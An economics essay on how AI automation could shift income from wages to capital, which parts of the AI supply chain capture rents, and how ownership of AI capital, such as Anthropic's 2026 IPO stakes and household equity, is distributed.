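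Restrepo proves that in this model, workers' total wages are at least as high after AGI as before. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. The proof covers only the total, so individual workers can still lose badly. It also requires labor and computing to be the only scarce inputs, and Restrepo says it fails if workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for other resources.

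That condition is hard to meet, because workers today depend on a lot of equipment. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines can do nothing. Workers are no worse off than they would be without machines, but that is a much lower standard than their current wages. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo's guarantee is relative to an economy without computing, while the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model starts from an economy where capital already makes labor valuable.

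Wages also depend on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is available but the algorithms are not, each breakthrough can displace a whole occupation at once. People whose work nobody can yet automate earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks.

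### How far the capital share can rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100 percent. He sets out three scenarios. In the historical one, capital and labor complement each other, and the capital share stays around 30 to 40 percent. In the transitional one, machines replace people easily, and the capital share climbs to 50, 60 or 70 percent, then stops. In the last, capital grows forever and the labor share approaches zero. Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel jump to the last scenario without considering the second.

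The last two differ in the return investors need. Investors stop adding capital once the return no longer covers its loss of value plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at about 3 percent a year. AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value annually, mostly because the rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes the hardware obsolete when next year's model arrives. New capital would then have to return at least 33 percent a year, however much capital already existed.

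Korinek and Suh assume that capital returns 50 percent a year before depreciation, so their full-automation scenarios would pass this test. With a lower return, growth could stop well before labor's share became negligible.

The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because labor competes with the amount of work chips can do, not with their total value. Suppose next year's chip costs the same as this year's and does twice the work. This year's chip loses half its value, and its buyer needs a high return to make up for the loss. But next year's buyer gets twice the computing for the same money, so the amount of work all chips can do could keep doubling even if their total value stopped growing.

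Albrecht also mentions scarce land and energy, which would make each extra machine less useful. This could stop capital from growing forever, but it wouldn't help workers much. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income to their slow scenario, in which wages otherwise rise indefinitely. With the resource added, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25. Part of the income that would have gone to machine owners goes to whoever owns the resource.

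Albrecht's account conflicts with the other models on whether labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for people. He writes that it would, regardless of how much capital there was. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker would earn the same income as a unit of capital, so equal amounts of labor and capital would each earn half of all income. Labor's share reaches zero only if capital also keeps growing.

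The argument about owners holds even if the capital share never reaches 100 percent, and Albrecht is right that it need not. Trammell and Patel put the historical range in rich countries at 20 to 40 percent, so a share of 70 percent would already be far above it. Albrecht's transitional scenario still moves a large part of national income to owners, although it leaves more room for wages and ordinary policy. He argues that taxing capital in that situation would hurt workers.

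### Paying for people

All these models could be wrong about what consumers prefer. The technology writer Ben Thompson and the economist Alex Imas have argued that people will keep paying for human work even when machines can do the same job. This already seems to happen in chess, where computers have beaten the best players for decades but people still pay to watch humans play.

Korinek and Suh consider what they call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests and judges, which a society reserves for people even though machines could do them. They find that enough such jobs can keep labor scarce and wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Restrepo, however, doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew them perfectly, never got tired and was always available. In his model, enough extra computing can make up for any missing human touch, so wages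 still have an upper limit, though a preference for people raises it.

That is plausible for a therapist, whose patients mainly want to get better. It is less plausible when the customer wants a particular person, such as a wedding singer who is the bride's cousin, because no amount of computing can replace her. If enough spending is of that kind, Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply.

How much people spend on human work matters more than whether any human jobs survive. If people always spent 30 percent of total income on services performed entirely by humans, the labor share could never fall below 30 percent. Trammell and Patel's condition for full automation is, in effect, that spending will not shift toward such services. They accept that some jobs may be intrinsically human, but they expect machine-made alternatives to keep their customers.

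Saving makes the condition harder for workers to meet. In Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, households eventually save 56 percent of output and invest it in more machines. Even if they spent a quarter of the remaining 44 percent on services performed by people, labor would receive only 11 percent of income. Those workers might live well because the economy would be vast, but capital income would still dominate.

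Demand for human work could preserve a sizable labor share without preserving most people's wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, automation can leave a shrinking group of superstars with ever-rising wages while most people's work loses its value. In live music, a few performers already earn a great deal while most earn little.

### The US labor share in 2026

Employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent, and this is still the latest figure. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, the labor share in the same quarter was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point. The fall was slightly smaller than in the second quarter but more than twice the 0.7 percent fall at the end of 2025.

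According to the share formula, adding capital per worker should raise the labor share if the US elasticity is below 1, as most estimates find. Something else must then explain this decline. Machines may have taken over more tasks, companies may face less competition, workers may have lost bargaining power, or the statistics may be misleading.

Part of the decline in the labor share is statistical. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes work by Zidar and Zwick, who attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since 2000 to changes in how business owners report their income. A dentist who owns her practice, for example, can take less salary and more profit for the same work. Most of the labor income reported as profit is in professional services, finance and health care, where owners often work in their own businesses.

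Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, finds that labor's share, correctly measured, has not declined at all since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. One of his corrections is for customs duties, which have surged and are paid almost entirely by private businesses outside farming. Duties go to the government, so counting them in business output makes labor's share look smaller even though owners receive none of the money. Prakken allows that AI may already be affecting vulnerable industries in ways the totals don't show, or that its effects may come later.

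In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compare the sharp fall in the labor share since the pandemic with earlier falls. They find that the share has moved with the business cycle much as it did before, and that reallocation within the economy has contributed about as much as in earlier periods. This doesn't rule out a role for AI, but a large new cause might have left a more distinctive pattern.

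Others do blame AI. An article by S&P Global (2026) calls it a leading contributor since the pandemic, and quotes an economist at Navy Federal, a credit union, who points to heavy investment in data centers whose returns go largely to shareholders. The article also cites firms that delay hiring because AI has made their existing staff more productive. Delayed hiring could lower the labor share immediately, while data centers take longer because they add to capital income only once they earn something. Some statistical evidence comes from a 2025 study by Minniti and others, cited by Growiec and colleagues, which found that AI development lowers the labor share across European regions.

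Of these researchers, only Prakken puts a number on AI's part in the US decline, and those results leave no decline since ChatGPT's release to explain. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted. They say this may be because AI's economic effects will stay modest, or because a much larger change has only just begun. In their model, almost all the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027, so the 2026 figures would be similar in either case.

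## Which kinds of AI capital earn the returns

When machines take over paid work, owners of capital as a group receive more of national income, but some may gain nothing. A chip factory, a data center and a share in OpenAI are all AI capital, and one could make its owner rich while another became worthless.

### One dollar through the supply chain

Suppose a law firm pays a dollar for a service that drafts contracts with AI. The application company that sells the service pays a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to use its model. The developer rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips from a designer such as Nvidia and pays for electricity and land. The designer pays a manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make the chips. With invented numbers, the dollar might divide like this:

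| Supplier | Receives | Pays other suppliers | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | 100¢ | 60¢ | 40¢ |
| Model developer | 60¢ | 45¢ | 15¢ |
| Cloud company | 45¢ | 30¢ | 15¢ |
| Chip designer | 25¢ | 7¢ | 18¢ |
| Chip manufacturer | 7¢ | – | 7¢ |
| Power companies and landowners | 5¢ | – | 5¢ |

Each company pays its staff from what it keeps, and the rest is profit. If several developers offer equally good models, the application company can threaten to switch, and its current developer may have to cut the price from 60 cents to 50. The application company then gains 10 cents, or the law firm does if application companies also compete on price. If chips run short, cloud companies will bid against one another and the chip designer will gain. The AI does the same work in each case, but the income goes to whichever supplier the others can't replace.

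In late 2026, the largest AI developers spend more than their customers pay them. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50 percent from the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar customers paid. Including the $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares that the loss leaves out raises that figure to $2.35 (the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026, for the share pay).

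Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the same quarter, but 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) warns that the two companies count differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The same issue may explain why OpenAI's estimate of its yearly revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion within a month. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full. If so, the drop came from accounting rather than lost sales, but Landymore writes that people took it as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed.

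Chip designers are in a much better position than model developers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that model developers face strong competition, but they accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated and that Nvidia's profit margins remain high. Nvidia had an estimated 98 percent of the market for data center graphics chips in early 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). AMD, Intel and Google have since tried to take some of that business.

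Cloud companies are among the main buyers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in. They can still be profitable, because a company that pays $30 billion upfront for chips it expects to use for five years deducts only $6 billion a year from its profit.

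Much of the profit from AI chips therefore comes from money that developers and cloud companies invest in the hope of later sales. If they invested less, chip profits would fall even if AI use stayed the same. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries.

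### What creates rent and what removes it

High fixed costs create rent by keeping some rivals out, because a newcomer has to train a model before it can sell anything. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading AI systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If training costs triple each year while the market doubles, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

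Scarcity also creates rent. Part of it goes to a small group of engineers, since a new developer often has to pay extra to hire them away from leading developers. Labor-replacing AI would presumably end the engineers' share, because it could do their research too.

Secrecy also helps the leaders. Most AI laboratories published their model designs fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but competition has since made them more secretive. Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop," in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, that developer's lead could keep growing until nobody can catch up.

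Customers may also find it hard to leave. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes a company that has cut its workforce and reorganized itself around AI. Its supplier can then raise the price and take much of what the company had saved. Suppose AI saves the company $1 million a year, and moving to an equally good rival would cost a one-time $300,000. The supplier can overcharge by about $300,000 in total before moving becomes the better choice. If all the leading suppliers raise their prices together, they can take nearly the whole $1 million every year. Carvalho thinks collusion might be easy if the government limits the number of firms and exempts them from some competition law. Without collusion, this source of rent is much smaller.

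Competition between laboratories removes rent, and it has been strong so far. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original version. Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three best models within 17 months.

Some developers also let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that downloads the weights can run the model without paying its developer, though it still has to pay for computing. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of such models from China. It explains that the models are cheap,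 easy to customize and good enough for the work. That limits what American developers can charge. According to *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), computing and engineering skill become the constraints once the model is available. Free weights could therefore shift profit from developers to cloud companies.

Rapid progress makes old models lose value, as it does old chips, because developers can't keep charging the same price once a better model is available for less. In January 2025, OpenAI's most capable public model cost $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input. By August, a better model cost $1.25.

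### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 1 cent per question to run. If customers ask 100 billion questions, one company can supply them at an average cost of 2 cents. Two companies splitting the market equally would each have to train a model, raising the average to 3 cents. But if customers ask a trillion questions, the averages are 1.1 cents with one company and 1.2 cents with two. A slightly better product from the second company could make up for the extra 0.1 cents.

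Goldstein and Salib rely on this relation between training costs and market size. They compare GPT-5's training cost, speculated to be about $1 billion, with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' requests and more than $10 billion in revenue. They also use the example of a table tennis ball factory. Once it reaches capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could. The example doesn't fit AI models very well, because a developer can copy a trained model onto more computers without training it again. One company is still cheaper in both of the calculations above, but their figures support the claim that its advantage may be too small to matter.

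Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that developers can stay slightly behind the leaders for much less money. Doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes 1,000 times as much, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power still gets about 79 percent of the leader's performance. Better methods also halve the cost of training a given model about every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million two years later. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. That figure excludes DeepSeek's research costs, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now repeat the result without paying for that research.

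On this view, leaders can charge high prices only for work that free models can't yet do, and only for about six months. The value of that lead depends on the work. Few people would pay much extra for slightly better summaries of their email, but a company in a billion-dollar lawsuit might pay a lot more for a slightly better lawyer. Leaders could therefore earn large rents from a succession of short leads. Goldstein and Salib think modest rents could be useful as a reward for developing better models.

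They also doubt that popular AI systems will attract ever more customers the way Facebook did. A Facebook user benefits when friends join, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little from other users. Conversations can provide training data, but developers now improve models mostly by having them practice on problems with answers a computer can check. Korinek and Vipra largely agree. The two sides still disagree about costs, customers' habits and the feedback loop in AI research. The last of these is the most serious threat to the case for competition, because it could make a six-month lag grow.

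Carvalho describes a more extreme outcome, which he calls a tail risk. With government backing, a few AI companies could borrow cheaply and buy up land, energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that sell AI applications. It would then matter little which supplier earned the rent, because the same company would own them all. But buying or building other parts of the supply chain can also increase competition, as when Google designs chips that compete with Nvidia's.

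Governments might also protect the leaders by restricting rival models in the name of national security, as Carvalho warns. The congressional report on Chinese models recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors. But it also recommends building up American open models, which would expose the leaders to more competition.

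Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about developers, owners in general could still receive most of the income. In one of their scenarios, the world economy grows 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue but keep only 1 percent of it, or $100 billion, as profit. Goldstein and Salib suggest that wealth might then be more equal than it is today.

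But the companies would spend the other 99 percent on running their models, mostly on computing and energy, and somebody would own the chips and power stations. If this equipment were worth $30 trillion and earned an ordinary return of 5 percent, with no economic rent, its owners would receive $1.5 trillion a year, nearly four times the developers' combined profit. The economic models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh also assume competitive markets, and in some of them nearly all income still goes to capital. Competition can keep a few developers from taking everything and still not restore workers' share. Goldstein and Salib allow that a company elsewhere in the supply chain might capture the gains.

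In *How to Count AIs*, a paper about legal responsibility for AI agents, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) see a "good chance" that, as things stand, the returns from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. They add that this isn't certain, because it depends on conditions in several markets.

### What present losses can show

OpenAI's losses don't rule out the possibility that AI owners will become enormously rich. Many internet platforms also lost money for years while they competed for users. According to Korinek and Vipra, the losses eventually drove most of them out, and the few survivors earned monopoly rents. Investors tolerated the losses because each hoped to own a survivor. But companies that will never make a profit also lose money, so losses don't show whether a company will become a monopoly or go bankrupt.

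Suppose two developers each take in $10 billion and spend $21 billion, so both lose $11 billion. The first spends $5 billion running its current models and $16 billion building new ones. The second spends $16 billion running its current models and $5 billion building new ones. If both stopped building new models, the first would earn $5 billion and the second would still lose $6 billion.

Goldstein and Salib think the leading developers are more like the first developer, and that their losses probably come mostly from heavy spending on research and growth. If they are right, their comparison of training costs with revenue overstates the prospects for competition. A developer that stops building new models will soon fall behind, so it has to keep paying for research, and a newcomer would need to match much of that spending. By their own account, the first developer's $5 billion profit wouldn't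 last long either.

OpenAI's recent results are ambiguous in the same way. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. But its total loss grew by $0.8 billion while revenue grew by about $3.3 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion. Nobody can tell whether selling more AI is bringing OpenAI closer to a profit without knowing how much of that increase will pay for later models.

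Investors evidently expect profits. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times, about eight times its October 2024 valuation. To earn 5 percent on that sum, it would need a yearly profit of about $62 billion, more than its current yearly revenue. A developer that raised its prices and kept its customers would be better evidence of market power than a high valuation, as would rivals that closed and were not replaced. OpenAI has recently been cutting prices to win business, which suggests that it can't yet charge what a monopolist would.

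### When profit moves to the next bottleneck

One reader of Laine's essay accepted that AI would replace labor but argued that "capital" would then be too broad a category to be useful, because profit would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. That would divide today's powerful companies, since retailers and firms that sell advertising still need customers with money to spend.

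Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. The reader answered that ice cream trucks are also capital, but that owning one is nothing like owning a rare earth refinery.

Such bottlenecks can move quickly. Suppose companies in a region own 120,000 AI chips but have electricity for only 100,000. They have already paid for the chips, so they will bid for electricity until its price takes up most of what a chip can earn. If a new power station then supplies enough electricity for another 50,000 chips, the price falls and chip owners keep more of what their chips earn. The region produces more AI services, but the original power company makes less money.

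In the 1990s, investors expected Cisco and other suppliers of internet equipment to become immensely profitable, but Carvalho points out that Google, Facebook and Amazon, which built services on top of that equipment, gained the most. He thinks profit could likewise move from AI models to applications if models become cheap. An application company with a small lead could then grow very fast, because it could add AI workers without hiring people.

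Owners of a bottleneck earn high returns for longer when others are slow to add to the supply. High chip profits have already attracted new designers, while power stations take longer to build. Nobody can make more land or mineral deposits, although better technology may reduce the need for them. The longest-lasting rents could therefore go to people who own no AI companies, like the owners of the fixed resource in Korinek and Suh's model.

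Laine's reply supports the claim that owners will gain at workers' expense, because an office worker who loses her job is no better off if her former wages go to a copper mine instead of a software company. But it doesn't support the claim that today's AI shareholders will remain the main winners. They can't simply buy each new bottleneck, because once everyone expects a mine to become valuable, its price rises and most of the gain goes to whoever already owned it.

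Investors can, however, spread their money. Suppose an investor puts equal amounts into AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers, power stations and mines. If four of the investments lose half their value and the fifth grows tenfold, the total is still 2.4 times what it was, whichever one succeeds. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company has no such protection. The moving bottleneck therefore threatens particular AI fortunes much more than it threatens wealthy families with varied investments, provided those families can buy all the assets that matter. They can't always do so, because OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027 and governments own many of the world's mineral deposits.

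## How many people own AI capital

A few thousand people hold AI company stakes that could support their families for generations. Tens of millions hold small stakes in the same companies through a fund or pension plan. Both groups own AI capital, so the claim that "the owners" will gain from automation depends on how large a stake counts as ownership.

### Founders, staff and early investors

The best figures for the people closest to the companies come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main owners, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), buyers in the public offering took 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. At that price, the main stakes were worth:

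| Holders | How many | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | 7 people | $139 billion |
| Employees | about 5,300 people | $232 billion |
| Amazon and Google | 2 companies | $308 billion |
| All buyers in the public offering | unknown | $94 billion |
| Individual investors among those buyers | unknown | about $14 billion |

Each co-founder has about 240 million shares, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The employees' total comes from *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). An equal split would give each employee $44 million, but early staff hold far more than recent hires. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million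 and 600 have at least $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) puts the number with $100 million at 400 or more.

The median employee would then have around $10 million, which would bring in $500,000 a year at a 5 percent return. Many Anthropic employees could therefore already live on capital income, at least on paper.

Outside investors also did well. Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm, turned $435 million into a $7 billion stake in Anthropic, as Fortune reported alongside Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google together invested about $51 billion and own 28 percent of the company, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that, if converted into shares, would raise its stake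 from 14.6 to 23.6 percent. The two companies' shares carry a full claim on profits but no votes.

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so anyone who owns shares in either company indirectly owns a bit of Anthropic, including millions of people with ordinary index funds. Most of them own very little of it. The poorer half of US households has 1.1 percent of the shares and mutual funds that households own, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If US households owned all of Amazon and Google, and the poorer half had 1.1 percent of both, its part of the two Anthropic stakes would be worth $3.4 billion, or about $50 for each of those households.

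### Households with shares

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates every quarter what households at different levels of wealth own. Its estimates show that in the third quarter of 2025 the richest 1 percent had $28.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds (*Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), and the next 9 percent had $20.9 trillion (*Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*, 2026). Within the top 1 percent, the richest tenth had $13.3 trillion, nearly half of the group's total. They had about the same amount in the first quarter of 2026 (*Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026).

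These figures provide a check on those that Trammell and Patel use. They report that in 2023 the richest 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of listed shares, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. The proportions have hardly changed since. If all households within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90.

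The true Gini coefficient can't be below 0.90, because giving everyone in a group exactly the group's average can never raise the overall coefficient. Trammell and Patel are too cautious when they warn that 0.90 is not a lower bound, on the grounds that reducing inequality within groups can sometimes raise it overall. Since holdings within the top 1 percent are so unequal, "well over 0.9" is a fair reading of the data.

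Their figure of 0.75 for wealth as a whole is harder to confirm. They originally gave 0.83, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, but changed it after that report went offline. Trammell suspects 0.83 was a mistake.

A Gini coefficient of 0.75 for US wealth is more likely to be too low than too high. The top 1 percent held 31.7 percent of US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Suppose the bottom 90 percent held 32 percent, and a quarter of Americans had nothing, as Trammell and Patel write. The coefficient would then be at least 0.68, even if wealth were divided equally within the top 1 percent, within the next 9 percent, and among everyone else who had any. The real differences within those groups are large, which would push the coefficient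 higher. Both 0.68 and 0.75 are far above the 0.42 that Trammell and Patel give for income, and their argument depends only on wealth being much more unequal than income.

They also report that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The other 58 percent owned some, mostly in small amounts. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) found that stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. But rising prices can produce such a record even if no new households buy shares.

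### Pensions, sovereign funds and foundations

The Gini coefficient of 0.9 leaves out workplace pensions, a more widely held form of capital, because the Federal Reserve counts them separately from shares. The richest 0.1 percent of households own about a quarter of shares, if Trammell and Patel's percentages are still accurate. But they have only 1.6 percent of the claims on traditional pensions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

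A traditional pension gives retirees only a weak claim on AI capital because it promises a fixed payment. If the pension fund's AI shares rise tenfold, a retired teacher usually gets the same monthly check. Her pension becomes more secure, and her former employer can contribute less.

A personal retirement account does pass the gain on to the worker, but the rich have much more in these accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026) shows that 10.6 percent of the money in them belongs to a group that makes up 0.9 percent of households.

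Sovereign funds can provide investment income to people who own nothing themselves. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. At a 3 percent return, it could pay each Norwegian $9,000 a year without shrinking. But citizens can't sell their part of the fund or spend it early. They are owners in a useful sense only if the government keeps spending the money on them, and in Norway they can vote on that.

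Foundations may soon own a good deal of AI capital too. According to Fore, Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would be about $111 billion at the offering price. The pledges aren't binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. A founder who kept the promise would still have $4 billion. The gifts could do a lot of good, but the people they help would not become owners, because a foundation's trustees decide who gets the money.

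OpenAI once had a more ambitious arrangement, which the blogger Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to a nonprofit. If OpenAI had captured a large part of the world economy, most of the profit would have gone to the nonprofit rather than to private investors. OpenAI has since dropped the cap.

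### Why a house is poor protection

About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly the family home. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is worse suited to benefit from automation than almost any other asset. It doesn't help make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich of the future won't want one of the million or so single-family houses around Kansas City.

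Rising land prices wouldn't necessarily protect homeowners. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homebuyers are therefore paying mostly for the building, which wears out, or for being close to other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to become less important sources of value.

Location may keep more of its value than pessimists expect. Retired people already pay to live near friends, restaurants and beaches, even though they don't commute to a job. But if the likely buyers of a house in Kansas City live on wages and those wages fall, they can afford less, and the price will probably fall too.

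Suppose two families each have $220,000. One has $200,000 in its house and $20,000 in shares, while the other rents and has all its money in shares. If shares rise tenfold and the house keeps its price, the homeowners will have $400,000 and the renters $2.2 million. Owning the house protects the first family from rising rents, which matters a great deal if they have no wages, but it doesn't give them an income that grows with the economy.

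Trammell and Patel are more confident about what companies will pay out than about share prices. Prices could fall even while dividends rise, so an investor who needs to sell then could still lose money.

### Getting in before the listing

A family that wants to move its savings from houses to AI companies may be unable to invest in new ones while they are growing fastest. That growth often happens while a company is private, when normally only founders, early employees and large investors can own part of it. Trammell and Patel gave the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which an American couldn't hold directly in a retirement account but the sultan of Oman could buy into.

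That example is out of date. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic listed five months later. Of the leading independent developers, OpenAI is still private.

Anthropic made some effort to include small investors. It considered reserving up to 20 percent of the offering for individuals (Dina, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, 2026) and reportedly sold them about 15 percent (Yicai, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that people in Europe, Australia and Japan could also take part. If the average buyer spent $5,000, the offering created about 2.8 million small owners, who together hold a little over 1 percent of the company.

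Trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Buyers who received shares at $83 were up 17 percent by the end of the day, while anyone who bought at the opening price was down 13 percent.

Most of the gains had come much earlier. Private investors already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Someone who bought at $83 would need the share price to pass $1,300 to match Sound Ventures' sixteenfold gain. Listing gives the public access only to the growth that is left, which may be large if AI does take over most work.

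Trammell and Patel expect privately held companies to become more important. A young technology company's value lies mostly in ideas that outsiders can't judge, and publishing the details would help its rivals. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more than the public would. Listing on a stock exchange also brings extra costs, which companies accept in order to reach more investors. If a few people owned almost everything, companies would have little reason to bear those costs, because the other investors would have little money to invest.

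As evidence, they say that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. The calculation appears to divide the value of private companies' stock by the assets of all nonfinancial corporations. If so, the percentage can rise simply because investors put a higher price on the same companies. Private companies also include family businesses such as car dealerships and supermarket chains, so the figure is weak evidence about AI start-ups.

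The two biggest listings of 2026 also didn't go the way Trammell and Patel predict. Anthropic had raised $65 billion privately in May, so it evidently had rich backers, but it still went to the public for another $92 billion. Perhaps AI companies need more money than even very large private investors can provide. If so, ordinary savers may be able to invest more often than Trammell and Patel expect, though still late.

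### What happens to the poorer half

Ownership figures like these determine how much a group loses when income moves from wages to capital. A group's part of national income is:

labor share × its part of all wages + capital share × its part of all capital

A group that earns 20 percent of wages and owns 3 percent of capital receives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 3 = 13.2 percent of income when capital's share of income is 40 percent. If capital's share rises to 90 percent, the group receives 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 percent, even though it has lost none of its capital.

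For the poorer half of US households, the 1.1 percent of shares and mutual funds is a better guide than 3 percent to what they own of companies. Their part of wages is less certain. The Federal Reserve ranks households by wealth, and a young surgeon with student debts belongs to the poorer half despite earning a high salary. The table therefore uses both 20 and 30 percent:

| Capital share of national income | 20% of wages, 3% of capital | 20% of wages, 1.1% of capital | 30% of wages, 1.1% of capital |
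|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 18.4% |
| 70% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The uncertainty about wages matters a lot at the top of the table but not at all at the bottom, where all income goes to capital and a group's share of income equals its share of capital. The 1.1 percent figure probably understates what the poorer half owns because it leaves out houses and pensions, though houses are the kind of capital least likely to gain.

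The poorer half of households can earn more even as their share of income shrinks. In the middle column, their share falls to about a quarter of its original level by the time the capital share reaches 90 percent, so they would still be better off if the economy more than quadrupled in the meantime. That would take about nine years at the 18 percent annual growth that Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios eventually reach.

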